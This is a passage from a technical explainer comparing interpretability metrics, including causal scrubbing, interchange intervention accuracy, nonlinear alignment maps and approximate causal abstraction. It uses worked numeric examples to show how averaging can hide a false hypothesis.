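The commenters proposed several alternatives to comparing average losses. The table applies most of them, as well as the comparison of loss distributions, to the three examples. The noise is normally distributed, and the losses are squared errors except in the offset example, which uses absolute error. All values are calculated from the set-ups above.

| Measure | Fresh noise | Offset | Repaired sine example |
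|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute change in loss | 1.27 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Distribution of losses | Same | Different | Same |
| Mean squared output distance | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Signed-rank test | No difference | No difference | No difference |

The mean absolute change in loss penalizes the harmless noise heavily, with a value of 1.27, which is more than the model's entire original loss. The measure can also miss a change in the output. If the original output is 1 too high and the scrubbed output is 1 too low, the loss is the same, so the measured change is 0. The commenter who proposed the measure suspected that opposing causes within a single example could still hide a mistake, but thought this would happen less often.

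Looking at the loss on individual samples has the same limitation, since it uses the same losses, but it lets a researcher look for patterns. In the offset example, scrubbing lowers the error by an average of 1 on arrays that end in +1 and raises it by an average of 1 on arrays that end in −1. Grouping the noise example by label would show no such pattern. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that Redwood Research had begun to look at losses this way. But this approach doesn't produce a single number, and the authors acknowledged in the comments that aggregate metrics are more convenient for someone who is repeatedly revising and testing a hypothesis.

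#### Comparing outputs directly

For a model that outputs probabilities, the critic suggested the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the original model assigns probability $p_i$ to outcome $i$ and the scrubbed model assigns $q_i$, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL divergence between the model's original and scrubbed output distributions is 0 when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and always gives the correct one a 60% probability. Scrubbing raises this to 90% on half of the inputs and lowers it to 40% on the rest, which reverses the model's preferred answer there. The average loss is still 0.51, because $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.6^2$. The KL divergence does show the change, since it is 0.31 on the first half and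 0.08 on the second, for an average of about 0.20.

One of the post's authors welcomed the suggestion but warned that errors could still cancel, because cancellation comes mainly from averaging a metric and not from the choice of metric. The critic replied that it was important to compare the two models' outputs with each other before summarizing. Averaging those comparisons is fairly safe, but comparing each model with the labels and then comparing the two averages throws away most of the information.

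The critic is right that errors can't cancel across inputs, because the divergence is never negative. But the author's warning applies if a researcher averages the scrubbed probabilities over draws before calculating the divergence. Suppose the original model gives two answers 50% each, and two draws give the first answer 90% and 10%. The averaged probabilities are again 50% each, so the divergence is 0, but if it is calculated separately for each draw, it is 0.51 both times.

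KL divergence doesn't work directly for models that output a single number. If such a model outputs 3.00 and the scrubbed model outputs 3.01, each puts all its probability on a different number, so the divergence is infinite. Another commenter suggested adding a little random noise to both outputs, or using a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Either works if the outputs are compared separately for each input. Pooling all the outputs before comparing them would fail on eca's original example, because a sine and a cosine take the same values equally often over a full cycle.

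Researchers can also keep the original loss function and use the original model's outputs as the labels. With squared error, this gives the mean squared output distance. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, using the model's full probabilities as labels gives the KL divergence plus a constant that is the same for every hypothesis. If the label is only the model's top answer, errors can cancel again. In the 60% example, the top answer is the correct one, so the average loss would again be 0.51 before and after scrubbing.

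Neither method needs correct labels, as eca pointed out. A researcher can therefore test a hypothesis on new, unlabelled data, which makes it easier to look for mechanisms that matter elsewhere. But both methods penalize harmless noise, and neither detects omitted components whose effects cancel within each output. LawrenceC raised this last problem using the sum of three sines discussed earlier, but agreed that requiring close outputs would let fewer false hypotheses pass.

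#### The signed-rank test

The commenter who defended averages suggested using a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether scrubbing makes performance worse. The standard test ranks the changes in loss by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the total rank of the increases with that of the decreases. The Bayesian version expresses the result as probabilities.

This test gives the result the commenter wanted in the noise example, because increases and decreases of every size are equally likely. But for the same reason, it doesn't reject the false hypothesis in the offset example, where changes of −2 and +2 are equally common. With squared error, the test would expose the problem, because the increases of 12 would rank above the decreases of 4.

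Ranking also reduces the influence of rare, severe failures. If scrubbing lowers the loss by 0.1 on 90 inputs and raises it by 5 on the other 10, the average loss rises by 0.41. The ranks of the decreases sum to 4,095 and those of the increases to only 955, so the test suggests that scrubbing usually lowers the loss. That is true, but it would be a poor guide for someone worried about the ten failures.

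#### Using more than one measure

LawrenceC still preferred loss because it is meaningful in itself, whereas people rarely care about the distance to the original outputs for its own sake. But LawrenceC also warned that a circuit that does well on one metric and badly on all the others has probably been overfitted to that metric. The noise example is an exception, since its average loss is perfect and its output distance is large for a harmless reason. When the two measures disagree, it is therefore worth examining what changed the outputs and repeating the test on data where the omitted part would matter if the hypothesis were wrong.

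## Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) also compares outputs one at a time, but it compares the network's output with the hypothesis's. Each trial makes the same replacement in both, and IIA is the share of trials in which they then give the same answer.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab works through one trial on a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum and then adds the third. The researcher suspects that a hidden unit called L3 holds the partial sum.

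1. Run the network and the hypothesis on the base input, [1, 3, 5]. Both output 9.
2. Run both on the source input, [4, 5, 6]. Record the hypothesis's partial sum, which is 9, and L3's activation.
3. Run the hypothesis on the base input again, but change its partial sum from 4 to 9. It now outputs 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the base input again, with L3 fixed at its activation from the source input. The trial succeeds if the network also outputs 14.

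The researcher doesn't need to know which activation of L3 stands for 9, because running the network and the hypothesized algorithm on the same source input gives a matching pair of values. *Causal Abstraction* notes that this fails if two inputs give L3 the same activation but have different partial sums under the hypothesis. In that case, no consistent translation from activations to partial sums exists, and the hypothesis is wrong for this choice of unit.

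In simplified notation, the definition in *Causal Abstraction* is

$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[N_i = H_{\omega(i)}\big]\Big].$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, drawn from a distribution $P$, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the hypothesis. $N_i$ and $H_{\omega(i)}$ are the outputs of the network and the hypothesis after these interventions, both expressed in the hypothesis's terms. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is how often the network and the hypothesis agree without intervention.

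### How the test differs from causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing changes only the network, and only in ways that leave the hypothesis's values fixed. In the example above, it could take L3's activation from [2, 2, 6], because the first two numbers also add up to 4, and the output should stay at 9. It could not take the activation from [4, 5, 6]. IIA allows either source, and the hypothesis has to predict the output for each.

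An Alignment Forum post by Erik and co-authors compares the two methods and gives an example where this matters. A hypothesis whose nodes only store their inputs passes causal scrubbing trivially, as does the exact copy of the network described earlier. But it fails the IIA test, because it outputs a list of stored inputs instead of an answer. A commenter replied that the restriction to swaps that preserve the hypothesis's values isn't fundamental to causal scrubbing, and that nobody had yet written up a version without it.

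Causal scrubbing is stricter in other ways. Unfolding the network into a tree lets it mix more inputs in one run. It also resamples the components that the hypothesis leaves out, whereas an interchange intervention leaves them to run on the base input. This makes IIA vulnerable to cancellation between components. Take the earlier sum of three sines and the hypothesis that only the first term matters. If the test replaces that term with its value on a source input $x'$, the network outputs

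$$\sin(x') + \sin(x) - \sin(x) = \sin(x'),$$

exactly as the hypothesis predicts. The false hypothesis gets an IIA of 100%, the same score it gets from causal scrubbing.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) recommend intervening on omitted components as well. They tried more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems with known explanations, along with deliberately broken versions of each. Only causal metrics reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones, and only if they also tested the variables that the explanation left out. In the sine example, replacing just the second term changes the output to $\sin(x')$, although the hypothesis predicts no change.

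### A regrouped sum

Suppose a network adds four digits as $(a + b) + (c + d)$, and a researcher believes it computes $(a + c) + (b + d)$. Each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Without interventions, the network and the hypothesis always give the same sum, so no test of ordinary outputs can reveal the mistake.

Now replace the first partial sum with its value on a source input $(a', b', c', d')$. The network outputs $a' + b' + c + d$ and the hypothesis predicts $a' + c' + b + d$. These are equal only if

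$$b' - c' = b - c.$$

The two sides are independent differences between random digits. A difference of $k$ has probability $(10 - |k|)/100$, so the probability that they coincide is

$$\sum_{k=-9}^{9} \left(\frac{10 - |k|}{100}\right)^2 = \frac{100 + 2 \times 285}{10{,}000} = 6.7\%.$$

For example, with the base input (4, 9, 6, 1) and the source input (3, 2, 7, 5), the network outputs 3 + 2 + 6 + 1 = 12, while the hypothesis predicts 3 + 7 + 9 + 1 = 20.

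IIA scores this miss of 8 the same as a miss of 1. A graded version replaces the bracket in the formula with a distance between the two outputs. With squared distance, the average is the variance of $b' - c' - b + c$. Each digit has a variance of 8.25, so the average is $4 \times 8.25 = 33$, and its square root gives a typical miss of nearly 6.

Causal scrubbing also penalizes this hypothesis, though less severely. If the graph treats the four digits as a single input, the scrubbed loss is 33 and the randomized loss is 66, so the score is 50%. As in the experiment on 24 orders of addition, the program makes no errors that could cancel.

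### Why errors can't cancel

Each trial scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so each failure lowers the average by a fixed amount that no other trial can make up. An IIA of 100% therefore means that every sampled trial succeeded. In causal scrubbing, however, a lower loss on one input can offset a higher loss on another. The graded version of IIA also prevents this cancellation if the test calculates a nonnegative distance for each trial before averaging.

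The earlier examples of cancellation show the difference. In the XOR example, the model and the hypothesis agree only when the two bits match, so IIA is 50% even without a swap, no better than guessing. In the offset example, a prediction that ignores the last entry matches the model's output at most half the time.

IIA also penalizes differences that may not matter. In the earlier example of harmless noise, the hypothesis predicts only the label, and the noisy output almost never equals the label exactly, so IIA is 0%. Erik and co-authors give a deterministic example, in which a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the hypothesis describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. A double pendulum is chaotic, so over a long simulation the rounding errors grow until the outputs no longer agree. A graded measure helps with the noise, but not with the pendulum, because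 its final outputs are far apart.

### The choice of interventions

The score depends heavily on which swaps are sampled. The table shows four possibilities for the regrouped sum. One prime marks a digit from the first source input, and two primes mark a digit from the second.

| Swap | Network's output | Hypothesis's output | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a + b + c + d$ | $a + c + b + d$ | 100% |
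| First partial sum | $a' + b' + c + d$ | $a' + c' + b + d$ | 6.7% |
| Both sums, one source | $a' + b' + c' + d'$ | $a' + c' + b' + d'$ | 100% |
| Both sums, two sources | $a' + b' + c'' + d''$ | $a' + c' + b'' + d''$ | 6.7% |

Taking both sums from one source always succeeds because it reproduces the source's answer. A test that used this swap half of the time and replaced only the first sum the other half of the time would give an IIA of 53% for the same false hypothesis.

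Swaps that could not have changed the output also raise the score. Suppose the output depends on a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for 90% of inputs. The base and source then have the same value in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of trials, so the hypothesis predicts no change in those trials. A researcher who paired the variable with an inactive part of the network would still get an IIA of 82%, as long as the network normally gives the right answer. An IIA of 90% would be less than halfway between the score for this useless pairing and a perfect score. Scoring only the trials in which the hypothesis predicts a different output would reduce the inactive part's score to 0%.

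Swapping one variable at a time can also be too lenient. Erik and co-authors describe a network that makes several copies of the same computation and outputs the majority result. Replacing one copy never changes the output because the remaining copies still form a majority. They constructed a hypothesis that wrongly gives the copies different jobs but still agrees with the network after any one swap. Swapping several variables at once reveals the error, and later versions of the method allow this.

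### What a match can hide

For a language model, a match usually means that the model's most probable answer is the one the hypothesis predicts. If a swap lowers the probability of that answer from 95% to 51%, the trial still succeeds. If a swap lowers it from 51% to 49% and another answer becomes the most probable, the trial fails, although the change is much smaller. Comparing the probabilities, for example with the KL divergence, would reflect the size of each change, but the hypothesis would then have to predict probabilities as well as answers.

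IIA also compares only final outputs. Erik and co-authors give the extreme example of a network whose output is constant. Any hypothesis with the same constant output scores 100%, however elaborate its steps. They call such invented steps "hallucinated circuits", and note that less extreme versions can occur whenever part of a hypothesis has no effect on its output. An IIA of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee that every intermediate variable in the hypothesis behaves like its counterpart in the network. Testing this directly requires translating activations into the hypothesis's values, which interchange interventions avoid.

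### Hypotheses that hold for only some inputs

An average of 90% also doesn't show where the hypothesis fails. It might fail occasionally on every kind of input or consistently on one kind. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a score of 70% means that a hypothesis is mostly right or completely misleading.

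Hypotheses that hold for different shares of inputs can have the same IIA. Suppose a hypothesis is exactly right for a share $p$ of inputs, and a swap succeeds only if the base and source both belong to that share. IIA is then $p^2$, so a score of 70% would mean that the hypothesis holds for 84% of inputs. If every input instead failed in 30% of its swaps, there might be no sizeable group for which the hypothesis holds.

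Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They searched each layer for the individual numbers, the sums of two numbers and the complete sum. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. In between, every other hypothesis was partly accurate, and the sum of the first two numbers was the most accurate of the partial sums.

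The hypothesis about the complete sum scored 100% at every layer. But it doesn't explain how the network adds, because swapping the complete sum just swaps the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model. They measure the strength of an explanation by the share of inputs that it doesn't assign to the trivial model.

Their method lets different hypotheses cover different inputs. For each hypothesis, they test every pair of inputs twice, so that each input serves once as the base and once as the source. The pair's weight is the fraction of these trials that succeed (0, 0.5 or 1). They then rank the inputs by total weight and add them to a group until the average weight would fall below a chosen threshold. The hypothesis with the largest group gets those inputs, and the process repeats with the rest. Inputs that no hypothesis can cover go to the trivial model.

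On a second task, GPT-2 small had to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, when the researchers required an IIA of 100%, single hypotheses covered about half of the inputs or fewer. One combination of two hypotheses covered 75%, and another covered 88%. When the threshold was 80%, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, alone or in combination, so the score no longer showed which hypotheses needed exceptions.

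The groups come from the test results rather than a rule stated in advance. They show a researcher which inputs the hypothesis works on, but not what those inputs have in common, so the researcher can't tell which hypothesis should apply to a new input. The average within a group also leaves out swaps with inputs outside it. A rule that correctly predicted group membership for new inputs would be stronger evidence that the network uses different methods.

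### Flexible alignment maps

So far, each variable in the hypothesis has had its own unit or group of units in the network. But networks often spread information over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and then apply the inverse to return to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search learns the map by adjusting it to make the network's outputs after swaps match the hypothesis's predictions as closely as possible. Researchers usually use a rotation as the map, assuming that the network represents each variable along certain directions.

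The IIA that results depends on the map as well as the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for essentially any network and any algorithm. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
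- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
- The network and the algorithm give the same answers on the task.

Roughly, the activations identify the base and source inputs, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. For each combination of inputs, it can supply an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The theorem wouldn't apply to a network that kept only the two partial sums in the regrouping example, because a partial sum of 9 could come from ten pairs of digits. It could apply if the same layer also kept the four digits, even if the network never used them again.

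#### High scores in untrained networks

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They compared three kinds of map: one that only selects neurons, a linear one, and a nonlinear one made from an invertible neural network.

Their first task was hierarchical equality. The input consists of two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The team trained a small three-layer network to do this almost perfectly. One hypothesis was that the network compares the objects in each pair separately. With linear maps, the IIA of this hypothesis dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the two comparisons were no longer available there. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached more than 80%, in the best of five attempts, in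 the first layer of a network that had random weights and had never learned the task.

For language models, the team used the two-name completion task described earlier. The hypothesis has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. The team tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger sizes learned the task, but untrained models of every size reached an IIA of 100%.

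The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and IIA with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. With only the eight-layer map, the researchers could not have told from IIA when the model learned the task.

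An untrained network has no learned method for tracking names, so the map must have supplied much of the computation that the IIA score appeared to show in the network. Each trial does match, but partly because the researchers trained the map to make it match. This problem differs from cancellation, where successes offset failures in the average.

Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations. A powerful probe can itself learn to compute the information. Restricting alignment maps to linear functions reduces this risk but may miss information that the network represents nonlinearly. They know of no principled way to choose between linear and more powerful maps, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. They add that even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so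 these maps may also have learned part of the task.

#### Does the map work on new inputs?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. On its account, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map lets us control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms, but a good explanation should also help predict behaviour in untested cases. Its example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces have the same expression. If the child has learned a general method for hierarchical equality, that method should still work when arrows replace the faces.

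The results of Sutter and colleagues give this reply some support. IIA was low when they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a different set. It was high when the test sentences were new but could reuse names from training, so an ordinary held-out test set was not demanding enough. Another point in the reply is that some of the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to find. For a hypothesis that simply copies the first object in the equality task, IIA stayed around 50% even with nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small. If they are right, the low score reflects a limit of the search and is not evidence against the hypothesis.

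Maps that work on new inputs can be useful. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer variants of a task correctly. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two others, and the variants changed the currency. This is a more convincing test than IIA on familiar sentences, but it applies only to a particular map and set of variants, so it doesn't support high scores elsewhere.

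### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't completely solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a network. Moving along one direction changes the output, and the other only separates the inputs, but together they can look like a variable the network uses.

To demonstrate this, the team invented a rule that no competent English model should follow: a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine one takes a plural verb, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Suppose a network's activations are (−1, 0) for "man" and (+1, 0) for "woman", where the first value represents gender and the second represents verb number, and the network uses a plural verb when the second value exceeds 0.5. If the test replaces only the component of "man" along the diagonal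 between the two directions with that of "woman", "man" moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The verb becomes plural, although the two words had the same verb number and the network never uses gender to choose the verb.

In the language model Pythia-1b, the team found a map that produced this effect strongly. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. The paper also proves that such maps exist whenever the inputs separate clearly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. A stricter version of the result covers rotations alone.

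An earlier dispute concerned a narrower case, in which one direction has no effect on the output and the other is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues called explanations that rely on such a pair "interpretability illusions". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet their definition. In the newer examples, both directions may be active and have ordinary uses, so checking for inactive directions wouldn't be enough to find such cases.

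The gender rule is too strange for a researcher to believe, but the second example is a plausible hypothesis from an interpretability benchmark. The hypothesis is that when Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, one variable records whether to carry a 1 into the tens column. If so, replacing this variable's value in 27 + 64 = 91 with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

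The team then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found at layer 20. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. If the model depended on this subspace to carry the 1, removing it should have caused many more errors. The team acknowledges that later components might have compensated, as in the earlier examples of self-repair. But the same carry signal could also drive maps that changed the answer by amounts other than 10, which would be surprising if the subspace held a genuine carry variable.

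## Approximate causal abstraction and the order of averaging and comparing

IIA compares a network with a hypothesis on every trial and then averages the results, whereas loss recovered averages the losses before comparing them. The theory of causal abstraction offers a general definition that covers IIA and many other measures, which makes it possible to work out what a comparison of averages can miss.

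### Exact abstraction

Causal abstraction treats both the network and the hypothesis as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. An intervention fixes some of the variables at chosen values, overriding their rules.

The hypothesis is an exact abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result:

1. Intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its activations into the hypothesis's terms.
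2. Translate the intervention into the hypothesis's terms first, and then run the hypothesis with it.

In symbols,

$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. $N_i$ now stands for all the values in the network after the intervention, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ for all the values in the hypothesis. The function $\tau$ translates values, and $\omega$ translates interventions. The equation covers every variable in the hypothesis, whereas IIA checks only the output.

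*Causal Abstraction* shows that three operations are enough to build any such simplification when each variable in the hypothesis stands for its own group of variables in the network. A researcher can drop variables, merge several variables into one, and merge several values of a variable into one. Its example is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers from the formula

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1 - x_2| + x_1 + x_2\big).$$

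One hidden unit holds $x_1 - x_2$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a second does the same for $x_2 - x_1$, and a third holds $x_1 + x_2$. Dropping the third unit and merging the other two into a single variable gives an exact abstraction. The last step merges values of that variable so that it records only which number is larger, and the output is that number.

The paper presents this final model as an exact abstraction too, but the abstraction fails when an intervention changes the hidden units. For example, if we run the network on the base input (3, 1) and replace the first two units with their values on (1, 5), which are 0 and 4, it outputs $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 4 + 3 + 1) = 4$. In the simplified model, the variable now indicates that the second number is larger, so the model outputs the second number of the base input, 1. The two models agree on every input when there is no intervention,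 but they differ here because the network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers, which the simplified model discards.

Some interventions have no translation, such as fixing only one of the two merged units, which sets only half of a variable. The problem also arises with the ideal gas law, where it is unclear what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant. A definition of abstraction therefore has to state which interventions it allows.

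### Three choices that define a graded measure

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) say that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. They discuss a model of El Niño that other researchers derived from maps of wind speed and sea surface temperature over the Pacific. Its predictions about the effects of wind on temperature were informative but didn't exactly match those of the detailed model.

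*Causal Abstraction* turns the exact equation into a graded measure:

$$S_{i \sim P}\Big[\text{Sim}\big(\tau(N_i),\, H_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big].$$

A researcher has to choose three things:

- $P$ is a probability distribution over interventions.
- Sim compares the two results of one intervention and returns a number. It can measure similarity or distance, so a high value is good in some versions and bad in others.
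- $S$ is a statistic that summarizes these numbers, such as the mean or the maximum.

IIA draws interchange interventions from $P$, sets Sim to 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and uses the mean as $S$. A different choice of $P$ and Sim gives the faithfulness score of LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. For LIME, $P$ covers only those inputs, Sim is the distance between the simple model's output and the network's, and $S$ is still the mean. LIME never intervenes inside the network, so its score can't distinguish two networks that produce the same outputs through different internal computations.

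The paper leaves the choices open because the right measure depends on the situation. For safety reasons, an explanation may need to be perfectly faithful on some inputs, while errors on others may be tolerable.

#### Adding in tens

The same paper illustrates the measure with a model that adds two whole numbers and a simpler model that adds only multiples of ten. The translation rounds each number down to the nearest multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, the detailed model gives 37, which rounds to 30, and the simple model gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds to 40, but the simple model still gives 30.

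The simple model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits. Otherwise it is correct. The mean error is therefore 4.5, the median is 0, and the maximum is 10. The two models agree 55% of the time.

All of these errors are in the same direction, so comparing the models' average totals would also give a difference of 4.5. Rounding to the nearest ten instead, with numbers that end in 5 rounded up, produces errors in both directions. For 15 + 15, the simple model gives 40 instead of 30. For 14 + 14, it gives 20, while the true total of 28 rounds to 30. The simple model is 10 too high for 15% of pairs and 10 too low for 10%. Its mean absolute error is 2.5, but its average total is only 0.5 too high, so comparing the averages would understate its error by a factor of five.

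### Taking the largest error

In Beckers and colleagues' basic definition, the distance between two models is the maximum error, meaning the largest difference between the two procedures' results over all allowed interventions and all settings of the external conditions. It is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between two results and can, for example, give a variable they don't care about a weight of zero.

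A maximum can be too strict, because abstractions are often meant to ignore strange cases. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the right average, but people who adjust a thermostat don't intend this. For probabilistic models, they therefore offer a version that weights each detailed intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the high-level one. This version averages the error over the detailed interventions, then takes the largest average across high-level interventions. For people who care mainly about serious mistakes, they also define a measure of the probability that the error reaches a chosen threshold.

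Averaging within each kind of intervention and then taking the worst average would help with the regrouped sum from the previous section. There, mixing a swap that always succeeds with one that rarely does raised IIA from 6.7% to 53%. Scoring each kind of swap separately and reporting the lower score would give 6.7% again.

Researchers usually have to estimate a maximum from samples, which can easily miss rare failures. If a hypothesis fails on one draw in 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that 2,000 draws will include no failures. The probability of a large error is easier to estimate. After 2,000 independent draws without a failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.15%.

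Small errors in the network can also become large ones in the hypothesis. Suppose an activation above 0.5 translates as 1 and any other activation as 0. An approximation that changes the activation from 0.49 to 0.51 has an error of 0.02 in the network but an error of 1 after translation, which is 50 times as large. Beckers and colleagues prove a bound that multiplies the original error by the largest such magnification. Reproducing a network's activations closely therefore doesn't guarantee a good abstraction.

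### Consistency without information

Even a perfect result can be worthless if the simple model discards too much information. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas measure inconsistency and information loss separately in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023).

Their first measure, interventional consistency, compares the same two procedures as exact abstraction, but for probability distributions over outcomes. They normally report the largest discrepancy over a chosen set of interventions, and mention the mean as an alternative. A model with only one possible state has zero error on this measure, because every outcome translates to that state and the two procedures always give the same result.

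The second measure, interventional information loss, is high for this model. It translates the simple model's result back into detailed terms and compares it with the detailed model's result. Suppose the detailed outcome is a digit that is always 3, and the simple model merges all ten digits into one value. The translation back cannot distinguish the digits, so it gives each a probability of 10%, whereas the detailed model gives 3 a probability of 100%.

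Two more measures start from interventions on the simple model instead. Zennaro and colleagues prove that, for a given abstraction, information loss is at least as large as any of the other three errors. But an abstraction that minimizes one error may not minimize another.

They demonstrate this with a detailed model of lung cancer and a simple one that links smoking to a health index. When they chose the abstraction for consistency, the two models almost agreed about smokers, and each gave a probability of 0.797 that the index was 1. When they chose it for low information loss, the probabilities were 0.681 and 0.799. But the second abstraction did better when they fed the simple model's result back into the detailed model to predict car accidents. The detailed model alone gave smokers a 0.766 probability of an accident, compared with 0.341 using the first abstraction and 0.680 using the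 second.

Neither measure accounts for simplicity. An exact copy of the detailed model explains nothing, yet it has zero error on both measures and also passes causal scrubbing. A researcher therefore has to judge separately how much a hypothesis simplifies the model.

### Where averaging first loses information

To compare Redwood Research's difference between average losses with the graded measures, let $d$ again be the change in loss on one input and one draw of replacements. Then

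$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{scrubbed}}] - \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{original}}]\,\big| = |\mathbb{E}[d]| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[|d|] \;\le\; \max |d|.$$

The absolute difference between the two averages is at most the mean absolute change, which is at most the largest absolute change.

The proof is short. Every number lies between minus its absolute value and its absolute value, so $-|d| \le d \le |d|$. Averaging all three parts gives

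$$-\mathbb{E}[|d|] \le \mathbb{E}[d] \le \mathbb{E}[|d|],$$

which is the first inequality. The second holds because no $|d|$ exceeds the maximum, so their average can't exceed it either.

The gap in the first inequality comes from cancellation across inputs and equals twice the smaller of mean harm and mean help. It is zero only if the replacements never help or never do harm.

The second inequality has a gap when errors differ in size across draws, especially when large errors are rare. Suppose a model has an original loss of 2 and a randomized loss of 6. Scrubbing raises the loss by 5 on one draw in 1,000 and changes nothing otherwise. No errors cancel, so the first two quantities are both 0.005, but the maximum is 5. Loss recovered is $1 - 0.005/4 \approx 99.9\%$. Taking absolute values would not reveal this failure, because averaging over all the draws makes it look negligible.

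In the variant of the offset example whose arrays end in −1, 0 or +1, each way of measuring the change gives a different value. The difference between the average losses is 0. The mean absolute change is 0.67 if we average over draws before comparing and 0.89 if we compare first. The largest change is 2.

#### The sign matters more than the order

Loss recovered can be made to fit the graded definition. If a researcher lets Sim be the signed change in loss and $S$ be the mean, the result is the same net change that loss recovered uses, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. *Causal Abstraction* technically permits this, since it puts the word "distance" in quotation marks and requires only that Sim return a real number.

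Comparing before averaging therefore prevents cancellation only if the comparison discards the sign. Beckers and colleagues exclude signed differences by requiring a metric, which is never negative and is zero only when the two results are identical. A commenter under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested the mean absolute change as a remedy. It is never negative either, although it isn't a metric on outputs.

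### The examples under each measure

The table applies these measures to the XOR and offset examples from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* and to the earlier example of harmless noise. The hypotheses are false in the XOR and offset examples, which use absolute error. The hypothesis is acceptable in the noise example, which uses squared error. The last two rows compare the network with the hypothesis on ordinary inputs, without any swaps.

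| Measure | XOR | Offset | Harmless noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net change in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute change in loss | 0.5 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Largest absolute change in loss | 1 | 2 | No limit |
| Scrubbed output equals original output | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Network's output equals hypothesis's output | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean distance between network and hypothesis | 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 |

In the offset example, the network and the hypothesis never agree, because their outputs differ by the last entry plus 2, which is 1 or 3. A hypothesis that added a constant 1 or 3 to its answer would agree with the network half the time, although it would be just as wrong about the last entry.

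The stricter measures again penalize the harmless noise. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a researcher can't use the maximum error. The probability of an error above some threshold would still work if the researcher can say how large an error must be to matter.

### Causal scrubbing as a test of a three-variable model

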